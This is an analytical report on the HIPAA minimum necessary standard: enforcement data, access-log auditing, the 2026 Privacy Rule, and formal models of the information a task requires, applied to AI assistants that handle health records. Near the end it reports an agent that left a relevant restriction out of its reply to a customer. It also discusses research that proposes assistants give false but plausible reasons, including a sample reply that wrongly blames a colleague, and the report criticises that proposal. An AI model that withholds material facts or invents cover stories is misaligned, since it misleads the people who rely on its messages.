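Excess disclosure was also not among the top five allegations in the complaints OCR resolved in 2024. The fifth most common allegation appeared in 122 complaints, so excess disclosure appeared in at most 122. OCR resolved 28,228 complaints that year, but the top five counts add up to only 1,951. OCR probably recorded allegations only for complaints it pursued, so dividing 122 by 28,228 would give a misleadingly small share.

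The rankings may also understate the problem because of how OCR classifies cases. Holy Redeemer's disclosure was clearly excessive, but the rule OCR cited would place it under impermissible disclosures. The published figures don't show how many other cases in that category involved disclosing too much information for a legitimate task.

Payments are rare for violations of any kind. By October 2024, OCR had settled or imposed a penalty in 152 cases, totaling about $144.9 million. That is roughly one payment for every 2,500 complaints, although some of the cases began with a breach report instead.

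### How violations reach OCR

OCR learns of most violations from complaints and from organisations' own breach reports. A person must normally complain within 180 days of when they knew, or should have known, about the violation. Of the complaints OCR resolved in 2024, it closed 62% without an investigation, often because the organisation was not bound by HIPAA or the conduct did not violate it. It resolved another 33% by giving the organisation technical assistance. OCR completed 1,370 complaint investigations and required corrective action in 663 of them.

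OCR can also open a review without a complaint. In 2024 it did so for every reported breach affecting 500 or more people, and these breaches accounted for 663 of the year's 730 new reviews. Only two reviews came from reports of smaller breaches. A breach the size of Yakima's, which involved 419 records, would probably not have led to a review in 2024 unless something else brought it to OCR's attention.

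The law also requires periodic audits, which could uncover violations that nobody has reported. OCR started none in 2024 because it lacked the money.

This system is poorly suited to detecting excess disclosure. A typical case affects one patient, far below the 500-person threshold, and that patient usually does not see what the hospital sent. An insurance clerk who receives ten unnecessary years of notes has little reason to report them and may find them convenient. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that hospitals rarely send too much.

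Hospitals are responsible for much of the detection. The Security Rule requires them to regularly review activity in electronic record systems, and OCR penalises organisations that neglect this. OCR found inadequate monitoring or review of system activity in six of the 22 cases from 2024.

### Searching for a reason behind each access

Hospitals can reduce the work of reviewing access logs with Fabbri and LeFevre's method, explanation-based auditing. Software searches for a reason for each access after it happens, and people review only the accesses for which it finds none.

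The software searches the hospital's other data for a chain of entries that connects the patient to the employee who opened the record. Suppose an orthopaedic surgeon opened the knee patient's chart on Tuesday. If the appointments table lists a visit with that surgeon on the same day, the visit explains the access. The same pattern, from patient to appointment to doctor, will explain many other accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre call such a pattern an explanation template. Their algorithms find templates by trying different connections between tables and keeping those that explain many accesses.

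Appointment records leave out many employees who help with a patient's care, such as a nurse who prepares a surgeon's patients every week. So Fabbri and LeFevre also inferred groups of people who work together, based on which employees opened the same patients' records. An appointment with one member of a group can then explain why another member opened the chart. In tests on data from the University of Michigan Health System, their method explained over 94% of accesses.

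At a hospital as busy as Rikshospitalet, which has about a million accesses a month, the remaining 6% would still leave 60,000 for people to review. At five minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time reviewers working 160 hours a month. If 99% of accesses were explained, 10,000 would remain, and reviewing them would take about five people.

Most of the unexplained accesses would probably be innocent. The phone calls and late test results that lead Norwegian staff to use overrides would often leave no matching appointment or order. If 100 of the million accesses were snooping and all 100 were unexplained, one in every 600 unexplained accesses would be snooping. A hospital that could check only 600 of them a month, chosen at random, would expect to catch one case a month.

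Reviewers are more likely to find violations if they first check staff who opened the records of celebrities, colleagues or people with the same surname. This would have helped at UCLA, and might have exposed the nurse practitioner who looked up her ex-husband. It does less to protect ordinary patients from a curious employee who doesn't know them.

Broader templates leave fewer accesses unexplained, but they can also explain improper ones. The guards at Yakima worked in the emergency department, so a template that accepted any employee who worked where the patient received care could have cleared them to open every emergency patient's chart. Inferred groups carry a similar risk. If guards regularly open the same charts as emergency nurses, the software may group them with the nurses, which would help to justify further snooping.

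The method also cannot detect an excessive disclosure that follows a justified access. At Holy Redeemer, the patient's request would have explained why an employee opened her record. To find the violation, a reviewer would have needed to compare the request with the documents the employee sent, and an ordinary access log contains neither.

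## Where does the minimum necessary standard give no clear answer?

To judge whether an employee sent too much, a reviewer has to know how much the purpose required. The regulation offers only the phrases "reasonable efforts" and "intended purpose", and people who apply it disagree about what those phrases require. In June 2016 the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises HHS on health data, held a hearing on the standard. In a letter to the health secretary, *Recommendation on the HIPAA Minimum Necessary Standard* (2016), the committee reported that witnesses agreed both that the standard still mattered and that organisations understood it poorly and applied it inconsistently.

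### How narrowly to state a purpose

The regulation measures necessity against a purpose but does not say how specific the purpose must be. Suppose a health insurer asks a clinic for records about the patient with the sore knee. Each of these descriptions of the request could be accurate:

| Stated purpose | What it would plausibly justify |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to pay for one knee injection | The note and diagnosis code from that visit |
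| Check whether the patient tried physiotherapy before asking for surgery | Physiotherapy and orthopaedic notes from the past year or so |
| Help the patient manage long-term health problems | Most of the record, including psychiatric prescriptions |

A sensible reading would use the narrowest description that still covers the decision the recipient has to make, but the regulation does not require this.

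The legal category of a purpose can matter even more than its breadth. When providers coordinate a patient's care, the Privacy Rule counts the work as treatment, and disclosures for treatment are exempt from the minimum necessary standard. When an insurer coordinates the same patient's care, the work normally counts as "health care operations", and the standard applies. A clinic could therefore send a list of medicines to another clinic's nurse without asking how much of it the nurse needs, but it would have to ask before sending the list to an insurer's nurse.

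The boundary is hard to draw where clinical and financial work overlap. In August 2025, OCR confirmed that providers may disclose information for treatment to "value-based care arrangements", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *HIPAA Privacy Rule in Focus* (2025). Payment in these arrangements depends on patients' results instead of the number of services, so the same information may help both to treat a patient and to calculate a payment.

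For some work, nobody can list the necessary data in advance. NCVHS gave the example of searching insurance records for signs that a treatment harms patients. The researcher does not know which diagnoses will matter, so the minimum may be "as much data as can be obtained". The committee asked HHS for examples of when a whole record is justified and what the justification should contain. The argument for broad access is strong for research that looks for unknown patterns but weak for a booking assistant, since a clinic can say beforehand what it needs to make an appointment.

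### What counts as a reasonable effort

The regulation does not specify how much time or money an organisation must spend on removing unneeded information before it discloses a record. In a two-doctor practice that keeps scanned paper records, someone may have to read 300 pages to send an insurer only the notes about a knee. A large hospital with searchable records could find the same notes in minutes, so sending the whole record might be careless there but reasonable for the practice.

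Witnesses at the 2016 hearing disagreed about whether this vagueness was a problem. Some wanted a standard working definition of "minimum necessary". Others saw the reasonableness test as a strength because requests vary so much. Adam Greene, a health privacy lawyer, complained about the standard protocols that organisations may write for routine disclosures. He warned of "drowning in a sea of standard protocols", because a hospital might need separate ones for admissions, radiology, the emergency department and many other sources of requests.

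The American Health Information Management Association, a professional body for health records managers, surveyed its members about the minimum necessary standard and received answers from 306 hospitals and health systems. About half said they had policies on the standard and a process for checking requests against them. Less than a third had a working definition or standard protocols to guide decisions. These figures are only a rough guide because the survey is a decade old and covered mainly acute care hospitals, and the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS) did not report how many members did not respond.

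The standard also leaves unclear what should happen when an organisation fails to meet it. Since 2013, organisations have had to assess violations as possible breaches, which can mean notifying the patient. NCVHS asked whether a provider commits a breach by sending an insurer more than it needs to process a claim. The definition of a breach excludes some honest mistakes, such as an inadvertent disclosure to another person whom HIPAA covers, and the committee could not tell which excessive disclosures still counted as breaches. A hospital could alarm patients over trivial errors by treating every excessive disclosure as a breach, but it has little reason to look for such disclosures if it never treats them as breaches.

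### Who decides what is necessary

The minimum necessary standard can be hard to apply when the organisation that holds a record knows what is in it but not what the requester's task involves. Suppose a county health department is investigating a hepatitis outbreak and asks a hospital for the complete charts of 40 patients. The hospital can see that some charts contain obstetric histories, but it cannot easily judge which parts the investigators need because it does not know whether they suspect a restaurant, a dialysis machine or a surgical instrument.

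The HITECH Act of 2009 made the holder of health information responsible for deciding how much a disclosure needs to include. According to NCVHS, Congress wrote this provision in response to privacy advocates and clinicians, who had objected that hospitals could defer to public health officials and leave nobody to check for overreach. But the Privacy Rule still lets the holder rely on what certain requesters say they need, including public officials, other covered entities and researchers with the right documents, if doing so is reasonable. HHS considered the issue when it revised the rule in 2013 and left the permission to rely on officials in place.

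The two provisions can be compatible if a hospital decides for itself whether to rely on a request and asks questions when the request looks too broad. If it defers automatically, the result depends on who is asking. Another hospital or an insurer has its own duty to limit what it requests. A health department acting as a public authority generally has no such duty under HIPAA, so the hospital may be the only party the standard requires to consider how much information to share.

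Contractors make the standard harder to apply. A business associate's contract with each client must tie its handling of records to that client's minimum necessary policies, and some business associates have thousands of clients. In the 2016 survey, fewer than half of the respondents whose contractors made disclosures for them knew what criteria the contractors used. NCVHS wanted HHS to state that business associates must meet the standard independently, with their own policies and evidence of compliance. This would suit an AI vendor that sells one assistant to many hospitals, because the vendor could build in a common set of restrictions and let stricter hospitals add more.

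### Needed and unneeded facts in the same sentence

Limiting access by category works well when a record has separate fields for insurance, test results and medicines, but doctors' notes often mix categories. A note might read: "Knee worse since she resumed running after the miscarriage; on warfarin, so no ibuprofen." An insurer deciding whether to approve knee surgery does not need to know about the miscarriage, but it may need to know that the knee is worse and that the patient cannot take ibuprofen, a cheaper treatment it might otherwise expect her to try.

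The clinic could send the whole note, black out part of it or write a summary. The whole note gives the insurer the original evidence but reveals the miscarriage. Blacking out three words would work here, but in another note the removed words might be needed to understand the rest, and a visible gap can suggest that the patient has something to hide. A summary can omit the miscarriage without leaving a gap, but it can also introduce an error, and the insurer cannot check it against the original note.

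The standard applies to each piece of information in a document, so in principle it could require a clinic to remove half a sentence from a note before sharing it. In practice, "reasonable efforts" probably doesn't require the clinic to edit every note by hand. Skipping these edits is harder to justify if software can propose them in seconds, although someone may still need to check that they haven't changed the medical meaning.

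NCVHS found that providers differed in how much they sent. Some sent only what the insurer had defined as necessary, while others sent more, perhaps even the entire record, and left the insurer to pick out what it needed. The committee hoped that national standards for "claims attachments", the clinical documents that support a claim, would reduce this variation. HHS adopted such standards in March 2026 in *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026), and organisations have two years to comply, according to Hall Render's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments and Electronic Signatures* (2026). NCVHS had warned that senders and insurers would still have to decide what to include. A common format makes an operation note easier to send, but the sender still has to judge which sentences in it the insurer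 needs.

### Whether software that reads a record has used it

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant must check whether a patient has ever reacted badly to a local anaesthetic. The answer might be in a dentist's letter from twelve years ago, or it might not be recorded at all. The assistant reads the patient's entire record, which covers fifteen years, and reports one line to the doctor. The hospital has used either that one line or the entire record, depending on whether reading by software counts as use.

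HIPAA's definition of "use", at 45 CFR 160.103, includes the "examination" and "analysis" of information within the organisation that maintains it. The definition doesn't require a person to do the examining, so, read literally, it means a hospital uses a whole record when its software examines all of it. HHS took a similar approach to storage in its 2016 cloud computing guidance, which treats a company that stores encrypted records for a hospital as a business associate even if the company has no key to decrypt them.

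The argument against the literal reading is that patients lose privacy when someone learns something about them. A database may scan a million rows to find one phone number, and no hospital would write a justification for scanning the other rows. If only one line about an anaesthetic leaves the software, the patient seems to have lost very little privacy.

The literal reading has better support in the text, and it still allows a hospital to use a whole record if it has a specific justification. Searching for an old drug reaction plausibly qualifies, because the reaction could be anywhere in the record, but booking an appointment does not, because the name, phone number and insurer are in known fields.

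The comparison with a database also has limits. A simple search tool returns the matching lines and does nothing with the rest. An assistant that has read a psychiatric note may mention it in a later message, or an outsider may trick the assistant into revealing it. A hospital could reasonably let a search tool scan the whole record but show the assistant only the results.

### The guidance that Congress ordered

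Congress tried to settle some of these questions in the HITECH Act, which ordered HHS to issue guidance by August 17, 2010 on what "minimum necessary" means. Until HHS issued the guidance, organisations were to use a limited data set, which leaves out names and other direct identifiers, where practicable. If a limited data set would not serve the purpose, they could apply the ordinary standard.

This interim preference for limited data sets helps with only some purposes. A hospital can compare recovery times after knee surgery using only dates and diagnoses, but an insurer paying a claim has to know whose claim it is. The preference also protects patients by hiding who they are, without removing irrelevant facts, so a limited data set about knee surgery could still include every patient's psychiatric history.

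HHS had not issued the guidance when NCVHS wrote its letter on November 9, 2016, more than six years after the deadline. Six of the committee's ten recommendations concerned the substance of the standard. The other four asked HHS to explain it better, publish draft guidance for comment, and tailor training to different audiences.

The main alternative to writing a protocol for every routine disclosure was to require each organisation to adopt a list of criteria, a procedure for applying them to requests, and a governance structure to oversee the decisions. This would probably have made decisions easier to explain and audit, but it would not have made them much easier to reach, because an employee applying a criterion such as "what does the recipient need to decide?" would still have to work out the answer.

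The committee also recommended keeping the treatment exemption. Some witnesses wanted the standard to cover treatment too, but conceded that this would need privacy technology that did not yet exist in practice. Others feared that it would harm patients, create legal liability and make the health system less efficient. Better software for filtering records would weaken the technical objection, but a doctor might still not see a fact that turns out to matter. The committee heard from no representatives of physician practices or long-term care facilities, which may have less capacity to filter records than hospitals do.

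### The 2026 Privacy Rule

In January 2021, HHS proposed changes to the Privacy Rule that it said would remove barriers to coordinated care. One change, described in Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, would exempt care coordination and case management from the minimum necessary standard. The proposal limited the exemption to work for individual patients. An insurer's nurse arranging home visits for one patient would qualify, but a programme that searched all members' records for untreated diabetes would not.

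Disclosures to providers for treatment were already exempt, so the change would have mattered most for insurers. A clinic could have sent a patient's records to an insurer's care manager without working out which parts the manager needed. Supporters could argue that a care manager often discovers what matters only after reading the file, and that clinics unsure of the standard may send too little. The main risk is that information a clinic sends to help a patient could later count against the patient when the insurer decides what to cover.

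HHS published the final rule on November 19, 2026, at 91 Fed. Reg. 74848, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. Organisations have until July 19, 2027 to comply, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed also describes a new permission at 45 CFR 164.506(c)(6), which lets covered entities coordinate an individual's care by disclosing information to social services agencies, community organisations and home-based care providers without the patient's authorisation.

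This permission determines whether a hospital may disclose information to such an organisation, while the minimum necessary standard determines how much. The permission therefore does not show that HHS also adopted the proposed exemption. Forecasts published before the final rule do not show this either. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) listed an exemption for disclosures involving health plans only as a possible change. The exemption's adoption remains unconfirmed, but it can be checked against the list of exemptions in the amended 45 CFR 164.502(b)(2). Unless that list includes care coordination, an organisation should assume that the standard still applies to care coordination disclosures.

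The proposed exemption covered health plans and providers, so it apparently would not have applied to a housing agency. If an insurer's care manager asks such an agency to help a patient with diabetes who has nowhere to keep insulin cold, the agency needs to know that the patient requires a working refrigerator, and perhaps why. It does not need to know the patient's HIV status or psychiatric history. HIPAA does not bind most housing agencies, so it is more important that the sender limit the information at the start.

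OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said she was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). There is no evidence yet either way, because the rule has not taken effect.

### When a patient's app receives everything

The final rule also makes it easier for patients to get their own records. Organisations must answer a request within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible extension, and cannot charge for access through a patient's app. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule* explains that patients can have an electronic copy sent to a personal health app of their choice if the organisation can produce it in the requested format. The copy may be extensive because the rule's definition of an electronic health record includes imaging, laboratory and billing data, as Pennic reports.

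Because the standard does not limit disclosures to patients, the hospital has no reason to trim the copy. If the patient with the sore knee asks the app to book an appointment, the app has to choose what the clinic will see. Without the app, a hospital employee might have made that choice under the hospital's policies. Patient-directed access can therefore move the decision from an organisation that has procedures for it to software that may have none.

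Health technology companies want patients' access to their records through apps to be even easier. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari welcomed the rule but pressed for simpler identity checks and records that AI can use. More usable records would help an assistant find the few facts a task needs, but would also make it easier for the assistant to pass on many facts the task doesn't need.

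A mistake about who is asking could expose the whole record. According to HIPAA Path, CHIME (an association of health information executives) and other organisations warned that a hospital must confirm the person's identity, find the right patient's record and check that the patient authorised the recipient. A request can pass one check and fail another. For example, an app might supply a real patient's correct details even though that patient never asked for the transfer.

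Accounts of the final rule differ on how demanding a hospital's checks may be. Gayed writes that the rule prohibits a check that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable. HIPAA Path writes that organisations don't always have to choose the least burdensome method, but may not impose unreasonable ones. Under either account, a hospital that demands a notarised form from every patient would probably break the rule.

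### Refusals that cite HIPAA wrongly

Some organisations share too little because they misunderstand the law. A clerk may refuse to send records to a patient's new doctor "because of HIPAA", although HIPAA permits the disclosure and the minimum necessary standard does not limit it. The new doctor may then repeat a scan or prescribe a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes.

NCVHS heard that some organisations applied the standard even to disclosures that patients had authorised, and said this was a mistake. A valid authorisation sets the scope, so the organisation should send neither more nor less than the patient specified. If a patient signs a form releasing ten years of records to a lawyer for a disability claim, the hospital should send all ten years, even if it thinks the last two are enough.

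A hospital might trim an authorised disclosure because it suspects that the patient signed under pressure, for example to get a job. NCVHS accepted that such pressure was a problem but thought HHS should address it through better rules for obtaining authorisations. This seems right, because a hospital usually cannot tell which patients signed reluctantly. If it trimmed every file, it might protect one applicant but prevent another from getting the job.

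HIPAA does little to prevent hospitals from being too cautious about sharing records with other doctors. It generally requires a hospital to give patients their own records, but only permits the hospital to send them to another provider. A separate federal rule against "information blocking", which HHS issued in 2020 under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, fills much of this gap. It applies to health care providers, developers of certified health software and networks that exchange records. They may not do anything likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires it or an exception covers it. A provider violates the rule only if it knows that the practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere.

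Privacy was central to the dispute over this rule before HHS issued it. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic record software, asked for a delay and said patients' privacy was at stake. Inserro (2020) reported in *HHS Stands Behind Final Rules on Interoperability of Patient Data* that the health secretary, Alex Azar, accused opponents of "scare tactics". Epic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since easier transfers could help its competitors. But its objection had some substance, because HIPAA often stops protecting a record once it reaches a patient's app. Don Rucker, the official in charge of the rule, called privacy a huge issue, but his point that most people love the convenience of their smartphones does not answer Epic's objection.

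In October 2026, HHS eased the certification requirements for health software but put off its proposals to revise the information-blocking rule, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026).

The minimum necessary standard and the information-blocking rule need not conflict. If the standard prohibits a hospital from sending an insurer ten years of notes, withholding the excess is not information blocking, because the law requires it. The hospital cannot use the same argument to withhold notes from a surgeon who requests them for treatment, since the standard does not apply to that disclosure. A hospital that withholds information in every unclear case may therefore comply with HIPAA but risk violating the information-blocking rule.

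## What does it mean for a task to require a piece of information?

The minimum necessary standard depends on what a purpose requires, but the regulation gives no method for determining this. A simple definition is based on whether the task succeeds. A disclosure is sufficient if the recipient can complete the task with it. A sufficient disclosure is minimal if removing any one fact would make the task fail. Over-disclosure means sending facts the task does not need, and under-disclosure means withholding facts it does need.

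### More than one minimal set

Suppose the patient with the sore knee has visited the orthopaedic clinic before, and the receptionist has to find the right file. The patient's family shares one insurance member number, and another patient has the same name.

| Disclosure | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | No | No |
| Name and date of birth | Yes | Yes |
| Name and member number | Yes | Yes |
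| Name, date of birth and member number | Yes | No |

The receptionist can find the file with the name and either the date of birth or the member number, so this task has two minimal disclosures. Neither the date of birth nor the member number is strictly necessary, because either can replace the other. If a rule allowed only strictly necessary facts, the assistant would send just the name, and the receptionist could not find the file. If a rule allowed every fact found in some minimal disclosure, the assistant would send both the date of birth and the member number, when one would be enough. A need-to-know rule therefore has to apply to the disclosure as a whole.

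Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, illustrate the same problem with the example of a doctor who must send a record to one of two specialists to reach a diagnosis. Sending it to either one is unnecessary, because the other would do, but the doctor has to send it to one of them. They therefore test a step by removing it and keeping the rest of the plan fixed. If the plan would still reach the diagnosis, the step is redundant.

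An assistant can find a minimal disclosure by starting with a sufficient one and dropping facts until it can't drop another without making the disclosure insufficient. The order affects the result, and dropping the most sensitive fact first does not always do the least harm. Suppose disclosing fact A does 5 points of harm, disclosing facts B and C does 3 points each, and the task needs either A alone or B and C together. An assistant that starts with all three and drops A first ends up sending B and C, which does 6 points of harm instead of 5.

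Whether a message is sufficient also depends on what the recipient already knows. A clinic needs a new patient's phone number and insurer, but it already has a returning patient's on file. An assistant can compare only the messages it comes up with, so *MNC* (2026), a design for limiting what AI agents tell one another, defines the minimum relative to a given set of candidate messages.

### Weighing a fact's value against its harm

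Many facts make success more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to tell the clinic about last year's knee scan. The clinic books a suitable appointment 90% of the time without the scan and 95% of the time with it. A suitable appointment is worth 100 points to the patient, and revealing the scan reduces the patient's privacy by 3 points.

The fact is worth the improvement it brings, which is 5% of 100, or 5 points. That exceeds the 3 points of harm, so sending the scan is better than never sending it. In general, if success is worth V, a fact raises the probability of success from p₀ to p₁, and disclosure does harm h, the fact is worth sending when V × (p₁ − p₀) > h.

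The assistant could also send the scan only if the clinic asks, which is a form of staged disclosure. Suppose a follow-up question subtracts 4 points for time and delay, and the clinic asks in exactly the 5% of bookings where the scan makes the difference.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Never send the scan | 0.90 × 100 | 90 |
| Send it at once | 0.95 × 100 − 3 | 92 |
| Send it only on request | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (3 + 4) | 94.65 |

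Waiting is better because the patient gives up privacy in one booking out of 20 instead of all 20. The points are invented, and nobody can measure a patient's privacy that exactly, but the comparison does not need much precision. Sending the scan at once is better than never sending it as long as the harm is below 5 points.

The advantage of waiting depends more on how well the clinic judges when to ask. If the receptionist asks for scans out of habit in half of all bookings, the net result falls to 95 − 0.5 × 7 = 91.5, which is worse than sending the scan at once. If the receptionist asks too seldom, in only two-fifths of the bookings where the scan matters, success rises to just 92% and the net result is 91.86.

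A recipient might not ask about something they have no reason to suspect. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) gives an example from online retail. A customer wanted to cancel an item in a pending order, but the system could cancel only the whole order. The AI agent noted the relevant context in its private reasoning but left this restriction out of its reply, and the customer confirmed the cancellation without knowing about it.

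Similarly, a receptionist may not think to ask about medicines, so the blood thinner in the knee patient's record could go unmentioned. A serious bleed is far worse than an unsuitable appointment. If avoiding a bleed is worth 1,000 points, a fact that lowers the chance of a bleed by one percentage point is worth 10. An assistant that knows the clinic plans an injection should probably mention the blood thinner without being asked.

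The assistant can also put the question to its own user. *ArguShield* (2026) describes a system that checks each value an agent puts into a call to an outside tool and decides whether to keep it, hide it or ask the user first. The system greatly reduced unauthorised releases, and agents still completed about 97% of tasks. However, the simulated user in that measurement approved every request, so the figure does not cover cases where real people refuse or get tired of being asked.

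### Acting for a purpose

These calculations assume that everyone knows what the task is. An auditor often sees only that someone sent a record and has to infer the purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, argue that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to serve that purpose as well as possible.

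They describe such plans with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making decisions in steps when outcomes are uncertain. The model contains:

- states, such as "the X-ray is unclear";
- actions, such as "send the record";
- the probability of reaching each state after each action;
- a reward r for each action in each state, which measures how well the action serves the purpose;
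- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The value of a state s, when the plan chooses action a there, is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that could follow:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

An optimal plan makes this value as high as possible in every state.

The main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The doctor takes an X-ray, which has a 90% chance of showing the problem clearly. If it doesn't, the doctor has to send the record to the practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis has a value of 12.

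Suppose the X-ray is clear and γ is 0.9. An immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, measured from when the doctor took the X-ray. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 9.72. No optimal plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray, so an auditor who sees in the log that the doctor sent one can conclude that the doctor broke a rule allowing referrals only for treatment.

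The ordinary model would allow sending the record after the diagnosis, because this would not delay anything. Tschantz and colleagues therefore also reject a plan if an equally good one stops sooner.

This kind of audit can prove a violation but cannot really prove compliance. If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record was the best plan both for treatment and for earning the practice a fee, so the log would look the same whichever purpose the practice had.

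The researchers surveyed people online to check whether their definition matches ordinary usage, and analysed 187 responses. Participants read about a hospital that promised to share records with outside specialists only for treatment. When an employee shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the employee had obeyed the policy. When the employee's only goal was to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the employee had broken it. Most people therefore judged the plan rather than the result, although the scenarios drew attention to plans by mentioning them.

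The researchers also used the model to work out when a doctor may read the records of people who might never come in for treatment. If the chance of seeing a particular patient was 1 in 10,000, reading that patient's record was justified only if it improved care about 9,700 times as much as studying general medicine would. This seems to rule out reading records just in case, but only because reading takes time the doctor could use to study. An AI assistant can read a record in seconds, so the same model would permit much more reading unless someone added a penalty for the loss of privacy each time the assistant opens a record.

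The account has other practical limits. An auditor has to know which actions were available and how likely each outcome was. Checking even a small model, with 16,250 states, took between four and 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. People also plan imperfectly, and they often pursue several purposes at once, which can make it unclear which purpose an action served.

The account also does not limit how much information someone sends. If "send the record" is a single action, sending fifteen years of notes with the X-ray counts as treatment just as sending the X-ray alone does. An auditor could fix this by modelling the sending of each part of the record as a separate action with its own harm to privacy. The auditor would then need the same calculation as for the knee scan, and would again have to put a number on harm.

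### Ignoring a fact after reading it

An assistant sometimes has to read facts that it should not act on, such as a psychiatric note it comes across while looking for a drug allergy. A later paper by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, defines what it means not to use such a fact. The agent has to plan as if it could not tell apart two situations that differ only in the forbidden fact.

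They illustrate this with an advertising network that has promised not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. One advertisement earns a reward of 9 from women and 3 from men, a second earns the reverse, and a third earns 7 from everyone. The network could always earn 9 if it used gender. If men and women are equally common and the network plans as though it does not know a visitor's gender, each of the first two advertisements earns 6 on average, so it should show everyone the third. Gender is useful for the task, but the promise still forbids using it, so usefulness alone does not justify using a fact.

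The definition suggests that a developer could test an assistant by changing only the psychiatric note in the record and checking whether the message to the clinic changes. If it does, the note influenced the message. The test requires access to the assistant, because a single harmless-looking message does not show what influenced it. Similarly, an advertising network with two equally good neutral advertisements could show one to women and the other to men, and each choice would look proper by itself.

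### Making a fact vaguer or replacing it

An assistant can share a less detailed version of a fact instead of sending it in full or leaving it out. An insurer that pays for knee surgery only after six months of physiotherapy may need a yes or no on whether the patient completed it, not the physiotherapist's notes. A clinic arranging an injection may need to know that the patient takes a blood thinner, but not which heart condition it treats. A disclosure is therefore minimal only if removing any fact, or making it vaguer, would cause the task to fail.

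*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways an assistant can protect its user's secrets when drafting a message. In one example, an employee needs time off for a job interview and does not want the manager to know why. The assistant can leave out the reason, give a vaguer one, or replace it with a false but plausible one, such as a training session. The researchers call the last strategy pseudonymisation.

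The researchers built 792 scenarios from PrivacyLens, an earlier collection of privacy-sensitive situations, and tested seven language models on them. Each model wrote a reply under each strategy and once with no protection. Another model played the recipient and sent two follow-up messages, which the tested model had to answer. A model acting as an adversary then tried to guess the secrets from the conversation. The table shows averages over the seven tested models.

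| Strategy | Exact guesses from first reply | Exact guesses after follow-ups | Usefulness (maximum 1) | Naturalness (maximum 5) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.4% | 33.6% | 0.95 | 4.41 | 0.694 |
| Leave out | 9.6% | 17.9% | 0.82 | 3.64 | 0.730 |
| Make vaguer | 13.7% | 25.5% | 0.81 | 3.41 | 0.664 |
| Replace | 15.2% | 19.1% | 0.94 | 4.35 | 0.764 |

The combined score multiplies usefulness by the share of private information that stayed private, with half credit when the adversary guessed the right category but not the exact fact. Replacement scored highest, but mainly because its messages were more useful. Leaving the fact out led to slightly fewer exact guesses, even after the follow-ups.

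Vaguer replies did worst of the three, and their leakage nearly doubled under questioning. Xiao and colleagues argue that a vague reply sounds evasive and so invites more questions. This is plausible, since many managers would respond to "a health matter" by asking whether everything is all right. But the researchers had told the simulated recipient to follow up if a reply was vague or avoided the point, so the experiment's design partly produced this effect.

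The choice of strategy also explained only 1% of the variation in the combined score, while differences between scenarios explained 98.4%. Often the request itself reveals the private information, however the assistant words it. For example, a request for a schedule that fits around an employee's chemotherapy already reveals most of what the employee might want to keep private.

The obvious objection to replacement is that it involves lying. Xiao and colleagues call replacement "disclosure management" and compare it to telling a manager "I have a personal appointment" instead of mentioning therapy. The comparison is weak because that statement is vague but true. They also point out that European data protection law recognises pseudonymisation, but there the term means replacing identifiers so that nobody can link the data to a person without additional information. The law does not endorse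 giving a manager a false reason for an absence.

Their better argument is that the manager needs to plan cover and can do so without knowing the reason for the absence. They limit replacement to facts about the user and exclude medical settings, legal proceedings and cases where a false statement could endanger others. But one of their sample replies breaks the limit to facts about the user, because it falsely tells the user's partner that a different colleague was responsible for a breach of confidentiality.

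Replacement is excluded in medical settings, so an assistant cannot use it for most of the disclosures that the minimum necessary standard governs. An assistant should not invent a reason for a clinic visit, because a clinician may rely on it. The assistant can still leave facts out or make them vaguer.

### Searching for the least disclosure

If an assistant can keep, blur or delete each of ten facts, it has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible messages to choose from. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) presents a way to search such a set for the most private version of a user's message that still gets a good answer from a chatbot.

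Their software marks the personal details in the message and then proceeds as follows:

1. It tries deleting and blurring each detail separately. If both spoil the answer, it keeps that detail unchanged.
2. It puts every other detail in the most private form that passed this first check, which is usually deletion.
3. It sends this version to the chatbot and stops if the answer is good enough.
4. If the answer is not good enough, it creates new versions that each reveal one detail a little more, and tests the most private version still waiting.

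A small language model picks the more private of two versions of a message. Its choices matched human judgements 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when the human raters largely agreed with one another. The raters largely agreed on fewer than half of the comparisons, so even ranking messages by privacy is partly a matter of opinion.

The researchers ran the search for nine chatbots. On everyday requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details and needed another 8.6% only in blurred form. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could do without 19.3%. So the information a task requires depends partly on how capable the recipient is.

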